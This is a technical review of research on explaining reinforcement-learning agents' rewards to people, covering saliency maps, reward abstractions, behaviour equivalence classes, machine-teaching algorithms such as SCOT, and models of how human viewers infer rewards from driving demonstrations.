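Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, spotted a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy losses from attacking its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its predictions still included such accidents after the random actions had stopped. An engineer would want to know about this flaw, but the bars could also mislead people because they show what the agent predicts. Someone who read them as the rules of the game would have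 thought the penalty for harming friends was far larger than it was.

No explanation was consistently best for predicting the agent's next action, and participants did not appear to improve with practice. At some decision points the agent acted counter-intuitively, such as by attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and every group did no better than chance. At one of these points, only 19 people correctly predicted that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, and about two thirds of them had seen reward bars. At four other points, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

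More surprisingly, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best at three decision points. Some participants with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen and found it confusing, when a simple rule about attacking the weakest enemy would have worked. The group's extra time also exceeded the extra time for bars and the extra time for maps combined. Its participants ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. So although the combined explanation produced the best descriptions of the agent, it could make the agent harder to predict.

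Other studies also give reasons for caution about saliency maps. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps highlighting the objects that influenced a Pac-Man agent were no more helpful for predicting its behaviour than plain screenshots. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations are often subjective and impossible to refute. After testing three types of map on Atari games, they recommended using saliency maps to explore ideas about an agent rather than to explain it. An explanation that refers to reward would probably be more useful to a person who wants to know an agent's reward function.

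### Comparing feature-space and policy-space explanations

The most direct comparison of ways to explain a reward function is *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, in which Sanneman and Shah tested a broad range of explanations on reward functions with different numbers of features. Stating the reward directly worked well but was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions were the next best for understanding, and with complex reward functions they were also associated with lower workload and more favourable ratings from participants.

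This suggests giving people the whole list when it is short and an abstraction when it is long. The ranking is less surprising than it may seem, because people who have just read a list of weights have an obvious advantage when tested on which features matter most, while people who have watched a trajectory must first infer the weights. The advantage should be smaller when people are tested on producing a route, since readers of the list still have to plan it.

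People often receive explanations while doing something else. Sanneman's thesis describes experiments that varied how many tasks participants performed at once, how many features the reward had and how many agents shared the work. The results suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload down. Abstractions seemed a promising compromise if they suited the domain, the context and the user. Participants also rated scenarios with more agents more favourably. Sanneman suggests that people may find many agents with simple, separate plans easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones.

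### How much detail an abstraction needs

If abstractions are a compromise, a designer needs some way to decide how coarse to make them. Sanneman and colleagues used a method from information theory called the *information bottleneck*. Let X be a square on a map, Y its reward, and Z the region to which an explanation assigns it. The method looks for the regions that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

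The first term is the number of bits of information that the region gives about the reward. The second is the *complexity* of the explanation, which is the number of bits that the region gives about which square it is. A higher β penalizes complexity more, which leads to fewer, larger regions.

For example, a map might have four equally likely squares, two worth 1 and two worth −1. The table lists some ways to group the squares into regions and gives the distortion of each grouping, which measures how badly the regions predict the rewards.

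| Regions | Complexity (bits) | Information about reward (bits) | Distortion | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two regions, grouped by reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − β |
| Two regions, each with one good and one bad square | 1 | 0 | 1 | −β |
| Four separate squares | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2β |

When β is between 0 and 1, grouping the squares by reward gives the highest value. Showing all four separately makes the explanation more complex without giving more information about the reward. When β is above 1, complexity outweighs the information gained, so a single region is best.

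The badly grouped regions in the third row correspond to the vertical strips that some participants saw. More detailed maps are normally more accurate too, so the effects of detail and accuracy are hard to separate. The researchers included these poor groupings so that they could compare maps that were equally complex but differed in distortion.

People tended to understand less when distortion was higher. Workload tended to rise with complexity, but this relationship was weaker. The correlation was 0.53 on the grid with random rewards, 0.23 on the grid where reward fell with distance, and 0.24 and 0.18 in the two colour tasks. Only the 0.53 correlation was significant. When the researchers pooled the two tasks in each experiment and allowed for the fact that some people give higher workload ratings than others, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments, by about 34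 points per unit of complexity on the grids and 39 in the colour tasks.

At zero complexity, where the map has only one region, the workload estimated from the fitted lines was about 80 for the grids and 156 for the colours. Different people took part in the two experiments, but a likely reason for the difference is the extra step of reading colour values off a separate picture. How an explanation presents its regions may affect workload as much as how many regions it has.

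Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer could decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the map with the least distortion at that complexity. The correlations for workload seem too weak for a designer to do this precisely for an individual. The researchers also planned for as few as three responses to each combination of grouping method and complexity, enough to estimate a trend but too few to judge a particular map.

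Exact solutions to the abstraction problem are slow to compute on large maps, although faster approximations exist. Some evidence also suggests that abstraction works better when reward varies smoothly, since distortion and feature ranking were more closely related for the smooth reward functions in both experiments. Scattered patches of mud would be hard to summarise as regions, so a designer might do better to group types of ground, as in the "bad ground" example.

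### One example of each form

A study that compares forms of explanation has to build a particular version of each. Its designers must choose which features to merge or how many important states to show, and a poor choice can make a good form look bad. If an abstraction beats a summary of important states, abstractions may be better, or this particular summary may have left out an important state, such as the charging station.

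The heat-map experiments indicate how much results can vary within one form of explanation. In the pooled analysis of the two grids, the estimated best-demonstration score was about 1.02 for a map with no distortion and 0.58 for a map with a distortion of 0.2, though both are abstractions shown as heat maps. A researcher who had tested abstraction using only the vertical strips might have concluded that abstractions hardly help.

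How effective a form of explanation appears also depends on the test. On the same grids, the estimated feature-ranking score for a map with no distortion was only 0.35 out of a maximum of 1. People who could find nearly perfect paths had evidently learned something from the map, so the low score is probably partly due to the ranking task, which asked them to rank all 25 squares by importance.

A study that compares one list with one summary can support only a narrow claim, such as "this list helped these people more than this summary did". That is useful to someone choosing between the two. To make a claim about lists and summaries in general, researchers would need to test several versions of each, made with comparable care, and find that the difference between the two forms was large compared with the differences among versions of the same form.

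### Whether the best form depends on the person

An average ranking could also hide that different people need different explanations. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay examined this in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (2023), with 17 participants who directed a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. The car suggested a direction at each junction and justified it in words, with a decision tree, or with a saliency map. After the first practice task, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones because the explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the time of day.

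On average, participants preferred words to saliency maps and saliency maps to decision trees. They also accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with words than with saliency maps. But about a fifth of them preferred decision trees to saliency maps, five of the 17 did best with something other than words, and some performed worst with the form they liked most.

Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that explanations need to be personalised, but their preference data support this better than their performance data do. Each participant completed nine main tasks with three kinds of explanation in rotation, so a person's "best" form is based on about three tasks, and luck alone would make some people look like exceptions. The explanations were also scripts that the researchers had written to justify driving advice, not descriptions of a reward function.

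*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* likewise concludes that no single explanation suits everyone, citing the wide range of scores within each group. But that range doesn't establish the conclusion, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation. A person who scored badly with reward bars might have scored just as badly with any other kind. To find out whether the ranking of the six forms changes from person to person, researchers would have to give each person every form several times and check whether the same form consistently worked best for that person. Letting people choose would be simpler, but in the driving study some of them would have chosen badly.

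## What a demonstration reveals about a reward

When a reward is linear, simple arithmetic determines how much a viewer can learn about its weights from the robot's behaviour.

### From a route to an inequality

A robot that maximises its reward never shows a trajectory that scores worse than another it could have taken. If μ lists the feature counts of the trajectory it shows, and μ′ lists those of an alternative, then

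w · μ ≥ w · μ′, which is the same as w · (μ − μ′) ≥ 0

The viewer can count the features of both trajectories on the map, so only the weights w are unknown. The inequality is a *half-space constraint*, which leaves only the half of the space of possible weights that fits what the robot did.

Suppose the delivery robot goes around a patch of mud in eight actions instead of straight through it in six. The counts of mud, recharging and actions are (0, 0, 8) for its route and (1, 0, 6) for the alternative. Subtracting the second from the first gives (−1, 0, 2), so −w₁ + 2w₃ ≥ 0, which means mud is at least as bad as two actions. If the viewer already knows that an action is worth −1, and m is the unknown weight on mud, then m ≤ −2.

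People can put a limit on how bad mud might be only if they see the robot drive through it. If the robot crosses one patch when a detour would have taken four extra actions, then m ≥ −4.

Giving up can also be an alternative. In one version of the delivery task, Lee and colleagues gave the robot a reward for delivering the package and let it leave the map at any time. If the robot spends ten actions on a delivery, the delivery must be worth at least ten actions. To find an upper limit on that worth, the viewer needs to see a map so muddy that the robot leaves at once.

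A map usually allows too many alternative routes to list. Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning contains a simpler test, which Brown and Niekum (2018) restate as a theorem in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test compares the robot's action in each state with every other possible action, assuming that the robot returns to its policy straight afterwards. If no one-step departure scores better in any state, no departure of several steps will either. This test suits a computer, but a person is more likely to imagine a completely different route.

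### Behaviour equivalence classes

The weights that satisfy all of a demonstration's constraints form its *behaviour equivalence class* (BEC). The demonstration is optimal under every one of them, so a viewer who has seen nothing else cannot choose between them. A smaller class means the demonstration has ruled out more weights, so researchers use the size of the class to measure how informative a demonstration is.

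With one unknown weight, the size is a length. The detour and the crossing leave m between −4 and −2, so the length is 2. With three unknown weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the possibilities cover the surface of a sphere, and Lee and colleagues measure the area that remains. Seeing the two-action detour, and knowing that the robot wastes no actions, leaves about 7% of the surface. Seeing the robot cross a patch to avoid a four-action detour reduces this to about 3.5%.

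The remaining strip is small in area, but it runs from one pole of the sphere to the other because neither demonstration involves a charging station. The viewer still cannot tell whether recharging is good, bad or irrelevant. A small remaining area therefore does not guarantee that the viewer has learned something about every feature.

A policy also has a behaviour equivalence class, which contains all the weights under which the robot would act as it does in every state. Demonstrations all come from the policy, so they cannot narrow the possible weights further than this class, but sometimes a single demonstration narrows them that far. Brown and Niekum describe a world of six cells, five white and one grey, in which the agent heads for one corner. From the cell beyond the grey one, it takes the longer route around the grey cell. This route alone gives the same constraints as the whole policy,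 which are that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white (3 times without discounting). A demonstration from another cell shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white.

A person who knows the policy's class can predict the robot's actions without knowing its exact weights. Suppose the delivery robot's maps never contain charging stations or more than one patch of mud. Detours on a grid always add an even number of actions, so anyone whose estimate of m is strictly between −4 and −2 will predict every route correctly. A more precise estimate won't improve their predictions until the robot moves to maps with more mud.

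### Why the most informative examples are hard to read

Demonstrations with more mud can also teach the reward more precisely. The figures below extend the same example but are not from Lee and colleagues' papers. Suppose three patches lie in a row, and the robot must cross all of them or none. Crossing them lowers its total reward by 9, so it takes a detour of eight extra actions but refuses one of ten. From both choices, a viewer learns that 3m ≤ −8 and 3m ≥ −10, so m is between −10/3 and −8/3.

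| Patches in a row | Detour taken | Detour refused | Range left for m | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 actions | 4 actions | −4 to −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 actions | 10 actions | −3.33 to −2.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 14 actions | 16 actions | −3.2 to −2.8 | 0.4 |

The range narrows because the two losses the robot chooses between become closer in proportion. With one patch it gives up 2 to avoid losing 3, and with five it gives up 14 to avoid losing 15. Few people can tell a detour of fourteen actions from one of sixteen at a glance, so most have to count squares. Someone who miscounts the eight-action detour as ten will conclude that m ≤ −10/3, which excludes the true weight.

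The size of a behaviour equivalence class therefore measures what a perfect reasoner could learn from an example. In one of Lee and colleagues' user studies, people who saw the most informative demonstrations did not do significantly better on later tests than those who saw less informative ones.

### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Machine teaching turns the choice of examples into an optimisation problem. In the general form that Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe, D is a set of examples and θ̂ is what the learner concludes from it. The teacher's problem is to

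minimise Error(θ̂) + η · Cost(D), where θ̂ = Learn(D)

The error is the teacher's measure of how far the learner is from the target. The cost is often just the number of examples, and η sets its weight.

In Zhu and colleagues' simplest example, a learner has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, using examples labelled as above or below it. A learner given random examples needs about a thousand. A learner who chooses which points to ask about needs around ten, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. The mud lessons bracket m in the same way, with a detour taken on one side and a detour refused on the other, but the available maps limit how close together the two can be.

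The teacher can only do this if it knows how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues also consider a learner that fits a line to its examples but shrinks the slope towards zero. To teach it the right slope, the teacher has to place the example off the true line, by an amount that depends on how much the learner shrinks the slope. A learner that didn't shrink the slope would get the wrong one from the same example.

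For reward functions, Brown and Niekum look for the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner can recover weights that lead to little or no regret:

minimise |D| subject to w* · (μ* − μ̂) ≤ ε

Here w* is the robot's true weights, μ* is the expected feature counts of its policy, and μ̂ is the expected feature counts of the best policy under the weights the learner infers. The learner does not have to find w* itself. Even a toy world has too many sets of demonstrations to try them all. Lee and colleagues' delivery domain had 25,600 possible demonstrations, which makes about 328 million pairs.

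### Eliminating as many weights as possible

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first algorithm for choosing demonstrations this way. It estimates the volume of weights that remain possible by sampling random weight vectors from a box and counting how many satisfy the constraints so far. It then adds the demonstration that eliminates the most remaining vectors, and repeats. This greedy method can miss the best set of demonstrations, but a general theorem guarantees that it eliminates at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best set of the same size would.

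The algorithm picks demonstrations that make intuitive sense. In one task, an agent had to reach a star over two kinds of ground, one with a much larger penalty than the other. The algorithm chose a single route, starting where the short way over high-penalty ground and the long way over low-penalty ground were about equally good. In another task, two goals were worth the same, and the algorithm chose starting points near the middle. It needed more than one route there, because a single route could also have meant that the agent was avoiding the other goal.

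Cakmak and Lopes compared these demonstrations with optimal routes from random starting points. A software learner needed on average 16 times as many random-start demonstrations to reach similar performance in the two terrain tasks, and 8 times as many in the two tasks with two goals.

People rarely choose such examples without guidance. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach the same tasks. Of the 40 who had no special guidance, only 5 picked an optimal set. The other 40 were told that a path is more informative when the alternatives are also good options, and 17 of them did. On average, this advice reduced the learner's remaining uncertainty in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and the paper's text and table disagree about which.

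### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum found that measuring volume can make the algorithm stop too soon. Suppose the delivery robot faces two patches of mud in a row, and the detour around them adds six actions. The mud and the detour each subtract 6 from the robot's total reward, so both routes are optimal, and a viewer who sees both learns that a patch of mud is exactly as bad as three actions. In the space of all three weights, the remaining possibilities form a flat sheet, which has no volume. The algorithm therefore measures no remaining uncertainty and stops, although the viewer knows nothing about recharging. Random sampling also estimates volumes badly when there are many features.

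Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does not use volumes. It first computes the robot's optimal policy and collects the constraints that define the policy's behaviour equivalence class. For the mud weight, the constraints might be m ≤ −2, m ≥ −4, m ≤ −8/3 and m ≥ −10/3.

Next, SCOT removes redundant constraints. It takes each one away in turn and uses linear programming to check whether the others still enforce it. The other constraints already limit m to at most −8/3, so m ≤ −2 is redundant. The constraint m ≥ −4 is also redundant, which leaves two constraints to teach.

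SCOT then generates candidate demonstrations from every starting state and finds which of the remaining constraints each one teaches. It picks the demonstration that covers the most, removes those constraints, and repeats until none are left. If one long route showed the agent taking an eight-action detour and refusing a ten-action one, SCOT would choose only that route. It would never show the one-patch examples because the harder ones imply them, though a person might prefer to see them first.

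Brown and Niekum also state a 1 − 1/e guarantee for SCOT. It is safest to read this as a guarantee about how many constraints a given number of demonstrations will cover. To cover every constraint, a greedy algorithm may need more demonstrations than the minimum, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Finding the true minimum may be impractical. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that the equivalent problem is NP-hard for a learner that copies actions instead of inferring a reward, so no known method is fast in every case.

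Brown and Niekum tested the algorithms on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration showed the robot's action in a single state, and the learner was a program. Policy loss is the learner's regret.

| Method | Demonstrations | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
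| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 s |
| Random selection | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.0 s |

The volume method selected too few demonstrations, even when it ran for nearly three hours. SCOT took about a second, and removing redundant constraints cut the number of demonstrations it selected by three quarters. With about as many random demonstrations, the learner chose wrong actions far more often than with SCOT's but lost very little reward, so most of its mistakes must have been minor. Careful selection helped the learner much more with predicting the robot's actions than with earning reward.

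### What these methods assume

These algorithms assume that the reward is linear and that the robot behaves optimally. They also assume that the learner knows the reward's features, considers every relevant alternative, and never miscounts. More recent work still relies on many of these assumptions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses the same half-space constraints to teach people, although in its learner model a weight that violates a constraint becomes less likely instead of impossible.

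Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any function of the situation. If the second patch of mud lowers the reward less than the first, a designer can add "already muddy" as a feature, but then the viewer has to know about that feature too.

The assumption of optimal behaviour is fragile. If the robot mistakenly takes a four-action detour round a single patch, a viewer who assumes the detour is optimal will conclude that m ≤ −4. But the viewer has already learned from the three-patch lesson that m ≥ −10/3, so no value of m fits both demonstrations.

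The viewer also has to know the rules of the robot's world. Someone who thinks that driving through mud takes two extra actions will think the two-action detour takes no extra time, and can conclude only that m ≤ 0. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) shows that learners who face different rules can need opposite demonstrations. In its example, a large reward is two steps away and a small one is one step away. A learner whose first step towards the large reward always succeeds should usually go for it, while one whose first step rarely succeeds should settle for the small one, so no single demonstration can teach both. Melo and Lopes also point out that the earlier methods are circular, because to construct the constraints, the learner has to know what the robot would do after each departure, which is part of the policy the lesson is supposed to teach.

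These methods don't account for what people can learn from omissions when they know that someone chose the examples for them. If a lesson never includes a charging station, a viewer might reasonably infer that recharging doesn't matter. Brown and Niekum built a learner that reasons this way, by evaluating how informative the demonstrations would be under each possible reward. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from SCOT's demonstrations than a standard learner did. But the same reasoning would mislead a viewer whose teacher had forgotten to include the charging station.

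### When the viewer does not know the features

Suppose a viewer doesn't realise that the delivery robot's reward includes recharging. They see the robot take the ten-action route past the charging station when an eight-action route would also have avoided the mud. To this viewer, the two extra actions make sense only if the reward doesn't penalise actions. If other demonstrations have already shown that it does, the viewer can't explain the route.

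*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that can't observe everything the reward depends on. Its simplest example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and move back and forth between the last two cells. The learner sees only that the agent stays out of the middle, so it could match what it sees equally well by going left, to the two worst cells.

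A teacher can reduce the learner's loss by giving a *worse* demonstration. If the agent moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner may end up using the middle cell and the one to its left. The learner loses some reward there, but much less than at the far left.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the *teaching risk*:

ρ = max w* · v, over all v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot perceive

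Here v is a difference in feature counts. If the learner simply lacks some features, and the weights are scaled to length 1, then ρ is the length of the missing part of the weight vector. The delivery robot's scaled weights are roughly (−0.64, 0.74, −0.21), so the teaching risk is 0.74 for a viewer unaware of recharging, 0.64 for one unaware of mud, and 0.21 for one unaware that actions count.

A learner who matches the teacher's behaviour as far as they can perceive it may still earn a different amount of reward. The difference is at most the teaching risk, ρ, times the distance between the learner's and the teacher's feature counts. A low teaching risk for actions doesn't make them safe to leave out, because two routes may differ by many actions but by only one recharge.

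Demonstrations alone cannot solve the problem, so Haug and colleagues also let the teacher reveal features. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, then gives demonstrations. For a viewer who knew only about actions, it would add recharging first, because that lowers the risk from 0.98 to 0.64, while adding mud would lower it only to 0.74.

In simulations on grids with 100 features, software learners did consistently better with this method than with randomly chosen features. They did almost as well as with a much slower method, in which the teacher simulated the learner's response to every candidate feature. Learners often did well even when the teaching risk was high, especially with little discounting, so the bound is pessimistic.

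The tutorials in Lee and colleagues' user studies had already revealed the features, so the results apply to people who already know the features. People who have to discover them may well find the same demonstrations much harder to interpret.

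## Modelling how people infer a reward from behaviour

Methods such as SCOT choose examples for a viewer who calculates reward without error and can tell the best trajectory from one that is very slightly worse. A passenger watching a car change lanes sees only roughly where it went, cannot compute its total reward, and cannot distinguish two merges that differ by a metre. Huang and colleagues therefore built several models of a viewer who makes mistakes, chose driving examples to suit each model, and tested which examples taught people best.

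### A viewer who updates beliefs

The viewer starts with a belief P(w), which gives a probability to each possible set of weights w. After watching the car in n scenes, they update this belief by Bayes' rule:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

Here ξᵢ is the car's trajectory in scene i, and P(ξᵢ | w) is how likely the viewer would consider that trajectory if the car had weights w. The car always drives optimally under its true weights w*, so the teacher can choose only the scenes. The algorithm searches for scenes that maximize P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ), the viewer's belief in the true weights. It adds the scene that raises this belief most, one at a time, and stops after ten scenes or when no other scene would raise it.

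*Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) uses a small example to show how much the choice of scene matters. A robot on a grid gets 10 for reaching a dark blue square, 1 for reaching a light blue one and −10 for entering a grey one. The viewer considers four possible reward functions, because either blue square could be the more valuable one and grey could be bad or harmless. If the robot starts beside the dark blue square, its single step onto that square gives no sign that grey is bad. If it starts beside the light blue square and travels all the way round the grey squares to reach the dark blue one, the viewer learns that dark blue is worth more than light blue and that grey is bad.

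Researchers still use this general approach. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also treats the choice of demonstrations as a Bayesian problem, and calls methods that reason about a user's beliefs a form of Bayesian theory of mind.

### Exact and approximate viewers

Everything now depends on P(ξ | w). A viewer who reasons exactly has the likelihood

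P(ξ | w) = 1 if w · μ(ξ) ≥ w · μ(ξ′) for every other trajectory ξ′ in the scene, and 0 otherwise

where μ(ξ) lists the feature counts of ξ. These are the half-space constraints in the form of probabilities, and any weights that violate one drop out for good.

Huang and colleagues relaxed this in two ways. Both start from ξ_w, the trajectory that would have been best under w, and measure its distance d from the trajectory the viewer saw. A *deterministic* viewer still either keeps w or eliminates it, but keeps it whenever the distance is within a tolerance τ:

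P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d(ξ_w, ξ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

A *probabilistic* viewer never eliminates anything. Weights become less likely as the distance grows, at a rate λ:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−λ · d(ξ_w, ξ))

They also tried three measures of distance, each of which corresponds to a different kind of mistake:

- *Reward*: d = w · μ(ξ_w) − w · μ(ξ), the reward that the observed trajectory loses under w. This viewer has trouble comparing totals.
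- *Physical path*: the average distance between the car's positions on the two trajectories at the same moments. This viewer has trouble telling similar-looking paths apart.
- *Strategy*: zero if both trajectories are of the same type, such as merging in front, and infinite otherwise. This viewer notices only the type.

With the strategy measure, the deterministic and probabilistic viewers are identical, so there are five approximate models instead of six. The probabilistic model based on reward has the same form as *maximum entropy* IRL, a standard method for learning from demonstrators who make mistakes, except that here the viewer makes the mistakes and the demonstrator is perfect.

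### Different conclusions from the same merge

An example shows how far these viewers can disagree. Suppose a car has four ways to merge into a lane with another car in it. Each way has a closeness score, for how near the merging car comes to the other car, and an effort score, for how much it accelerates, brakes and waits.

| Manoeuvre | Closeness | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in very tightly | 8 | 1 |
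| Cut in tightly | 5 | 2 |
| Merge in front, leaving some room | 4 | 3 |
| Merge behind | 2 | 6 |

The reward is −(s × closeness + effort), and the viewer wants to know s, the penalty for closeness. The viewer thinks s is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.6. The true value is 1.2, so the car merges in front and leaves some room, for a total reward of −7.8. Cutting in tightly would have given −8, and merging behind would have given −8.4.

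The next table shows what an exact viewer and three deterministic viewers conclude. The tolerance is 0.5 for the viewer who compares rewards and 3 metres for the viewer who compares paths.

| Possible s | Best manoeuvre under s | Reward lost by the merge shown | Average distance from the merge shown | Viewers who keep this s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cut in very tightly | 1.2 | 5 m | Strategy |
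| 0.9 | Cut in tightly | 0.1 | 1 m | Reward, path, strategy |
| 1.2 | Merge in front, leaving some room | 0 | 0 m | All |
| 1.6 | Merge behind | 0.2 | 12 m | Reward |

The exact viewer is now certain that s is 1.2. The path viewer cannot tell 1.2 from 0.9 and gives each a probability of one half. The strategy viewer knows only that this car would merge in front, so they still consider three values, including the most reckless one. The reward viewer also still considers three values. One of them is 1.6, even though a car with that value would have merged behind, because the two manoeuvres are almost equally good at s = 1.6. A probabilistic path viewer with λ = 1 per metre would give 1.2 a probability of about 73% and 0.9 about 27%.

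A teacher who assumed an exact viewer would end the lesson here, while one who assumed a path viewer would look for a second scene where cars with s = 0.9 and s = 1.2 take clearly different paths.

### Testing the models on people

Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 scenes on a simulated three-lane highway, each with a self-driving car and one other car. In two thirds of the scenes, the self-driving car can reach its goal without dealing with the other car. The rest fall into three types, each with two possible strategies. When merging, the self-driving car can speed up and go in front of the other car or slow down and go behind. When the other car is ahead, it can stay behind or pass. When the other car is tailgating, it can change lanes or speed up.

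The reward had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The researchers chose weights for a car that was not overly cautious about keeping its distance. They represented the viewer's possible beliefs as 1,000 random sets of weights.

The algorithm chose a single scene for the exact viewer, because every other set of weights would have produced a trajectory at least slightly different from the one shown. It chose more scenes for the approximate viewers.

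The researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups, one for each viewer model. They excluded 30 who could not say afterwards what the car's two possible goals had been, which left 161. After watching the examples, participants saw six new scenes with four trajectories each. In each scene, they picked the trajectory that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was their confidence rating, counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong.

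The deterministic model based on physical paths was the best approximate model. Its examples led to significantly better scores than the single example chosen for a viewer assumed to do exact inference (p = 0.025). The other approximate models did about as well as exact inference, even though they produced more examples. Across the groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with scores (r = 0.03).

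Among the approximate models, path distance did best and reward distance worst, though the effect of the distance measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). This ranking makes sense in the merging example, where the reward-distance model treats two paths as similar because their total rewards are close, despite a 12-metre difference between them. A person would see that difference immediately but could not compute the totals. Whether the models eliminated weights or only lowered their probability made no detectable difference.

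The evidence for the best model is weaker than its p-value indicates, because the researchers picked it from five models after seeing the scores, then compared it with exact inference on those same scores. A standard correction for five comparisons would require p < 0.01. They also set τ and λ by a rule of thumb instead of estimating them from people. For each model, they tried powers of ten and kept the value that led to the most varied lesson, as long as belief in the true weights rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. A model that did badly might have done better with another setting.

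### Showing every driving strategy

A second study tested whether choosing the examples helped at all. Another 28 people (after exclusions) watched the car in eight random scenes, as a passenger might during ordinary rides. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness. People who had seen the best model's examples scored higher than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and people who had seen the exact viewer's single example seemed to do worse than this group.

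On individual questions, participants did well when the strategy was one they had seen and badly when it was the opposite. People who had seen the car merge in front, but never behind, did worse on a scene where it merged behind than people who had seen no merges. They had apparently concluded that this car always merges in front.

A simple count of "helpful" examples captures the pattern. For each strategy, it is the number of examples that show the strategy or, if none do, minus the number that show its opposite. After two merges in front and none behind, the count is 2 for merging in front and −2 for merging behind. This count correlated with average scores at 0.83. That figure probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers devised the count after seeing the data and averages over groups usually correlate more strongly than individual answers do. Still, it is far higher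 than the correlation between scores and the total number of examples.

A viewer inferring weights would not behave like this. In the merging example, someone who had worked out that s was about 1.2 would expect the same car to merge behind whenever merging in front was dangerous enough, even if they had never seen it do so.

Huang and colleagues then added a bonus for each strategy that a lesson covers:

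maximise P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of strategies shown)

The bonus ν is zero while another example would noticeably raise the belief in w*, and one after that. The lesson therefore starts with the examples that score highest under the viewer model, then fills the gaps.

They tested this on 53 more people (after exclusions). Some saw the best model's examples with any missing strategies filled in, and others saw one random scene for each of eight categories of trajectory. The first group scored best of all, significantly better than the group that saw ordinary random scenes (p = 0.049). The second group did not differ significantly from the ordinary random group (p = 0.159). People seem to need examples that are informative and also cover every strategy.

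These effects are small and come from small groups. The p-value of 0.049 would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons, as the researchers acknowledge. They also report a marginal overall effect of coverage (p = 0.07), but their F statistic of 1.82 (1 and 107 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. The count of helpful examples is better evidence for coverage than this comparison.

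### The cost of a wrong learner model

The 2019 journal version by Huang and colleagues added a stronger model of how people learn and an analysis of what happens when the teacher's model is wrong. Huang's thesis describes both in detail.

The researchers taught simulated viewers, each of which followed one of the models exactly, using both their own lessons and those designed for the others. Every viewer learned best from its own lesson. But the exact viewer learned equally well from every lesson, including the random one, while none of the approximate viewers learned much from random scenes. Overestimating a viewer therefore impairs learning much more than underestimating one. An exact viewer given a lesson designed for a less precise viewer only sees a few unnecessary examples.

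How well viewers learned also depended on how cautious they were about ruling out weights. Viewers half as cautious as the teacher assumed usually learned well from lessons for approximate viewers, but those twice as cautious ended up with a belief in the true weights close to zero, whichever lesson they got. This is a problem for the study on people because the researchers guessed the level of caution, considering only powers of ten.

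The viewer may also overlook a feature. When software viewers ignored either acceleration or turning, teaching became much less effective. In half of the scenes chosen as examples, the car's trajectory was no longer the best under the weights the viewer should have inferred. An exact viewer who sees such a trajectory permanently eliminates the right answer. The path-based deterministic model was slightly more robust than the others, particularly when viewers ignored acceleration. Huang suggests that real participants may have overlooked acceleration too, since they watched the car on video and could not feel it brake.

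Viewers who considered a feature that the car ignored learned as well as those with the correct list of features. However, the scoring left out the weight they gave to the extra feature. Someone who had learned all the real trade-offs but believed that turning carried a large penalty would have received full marks and might still have predicted the wrong route.

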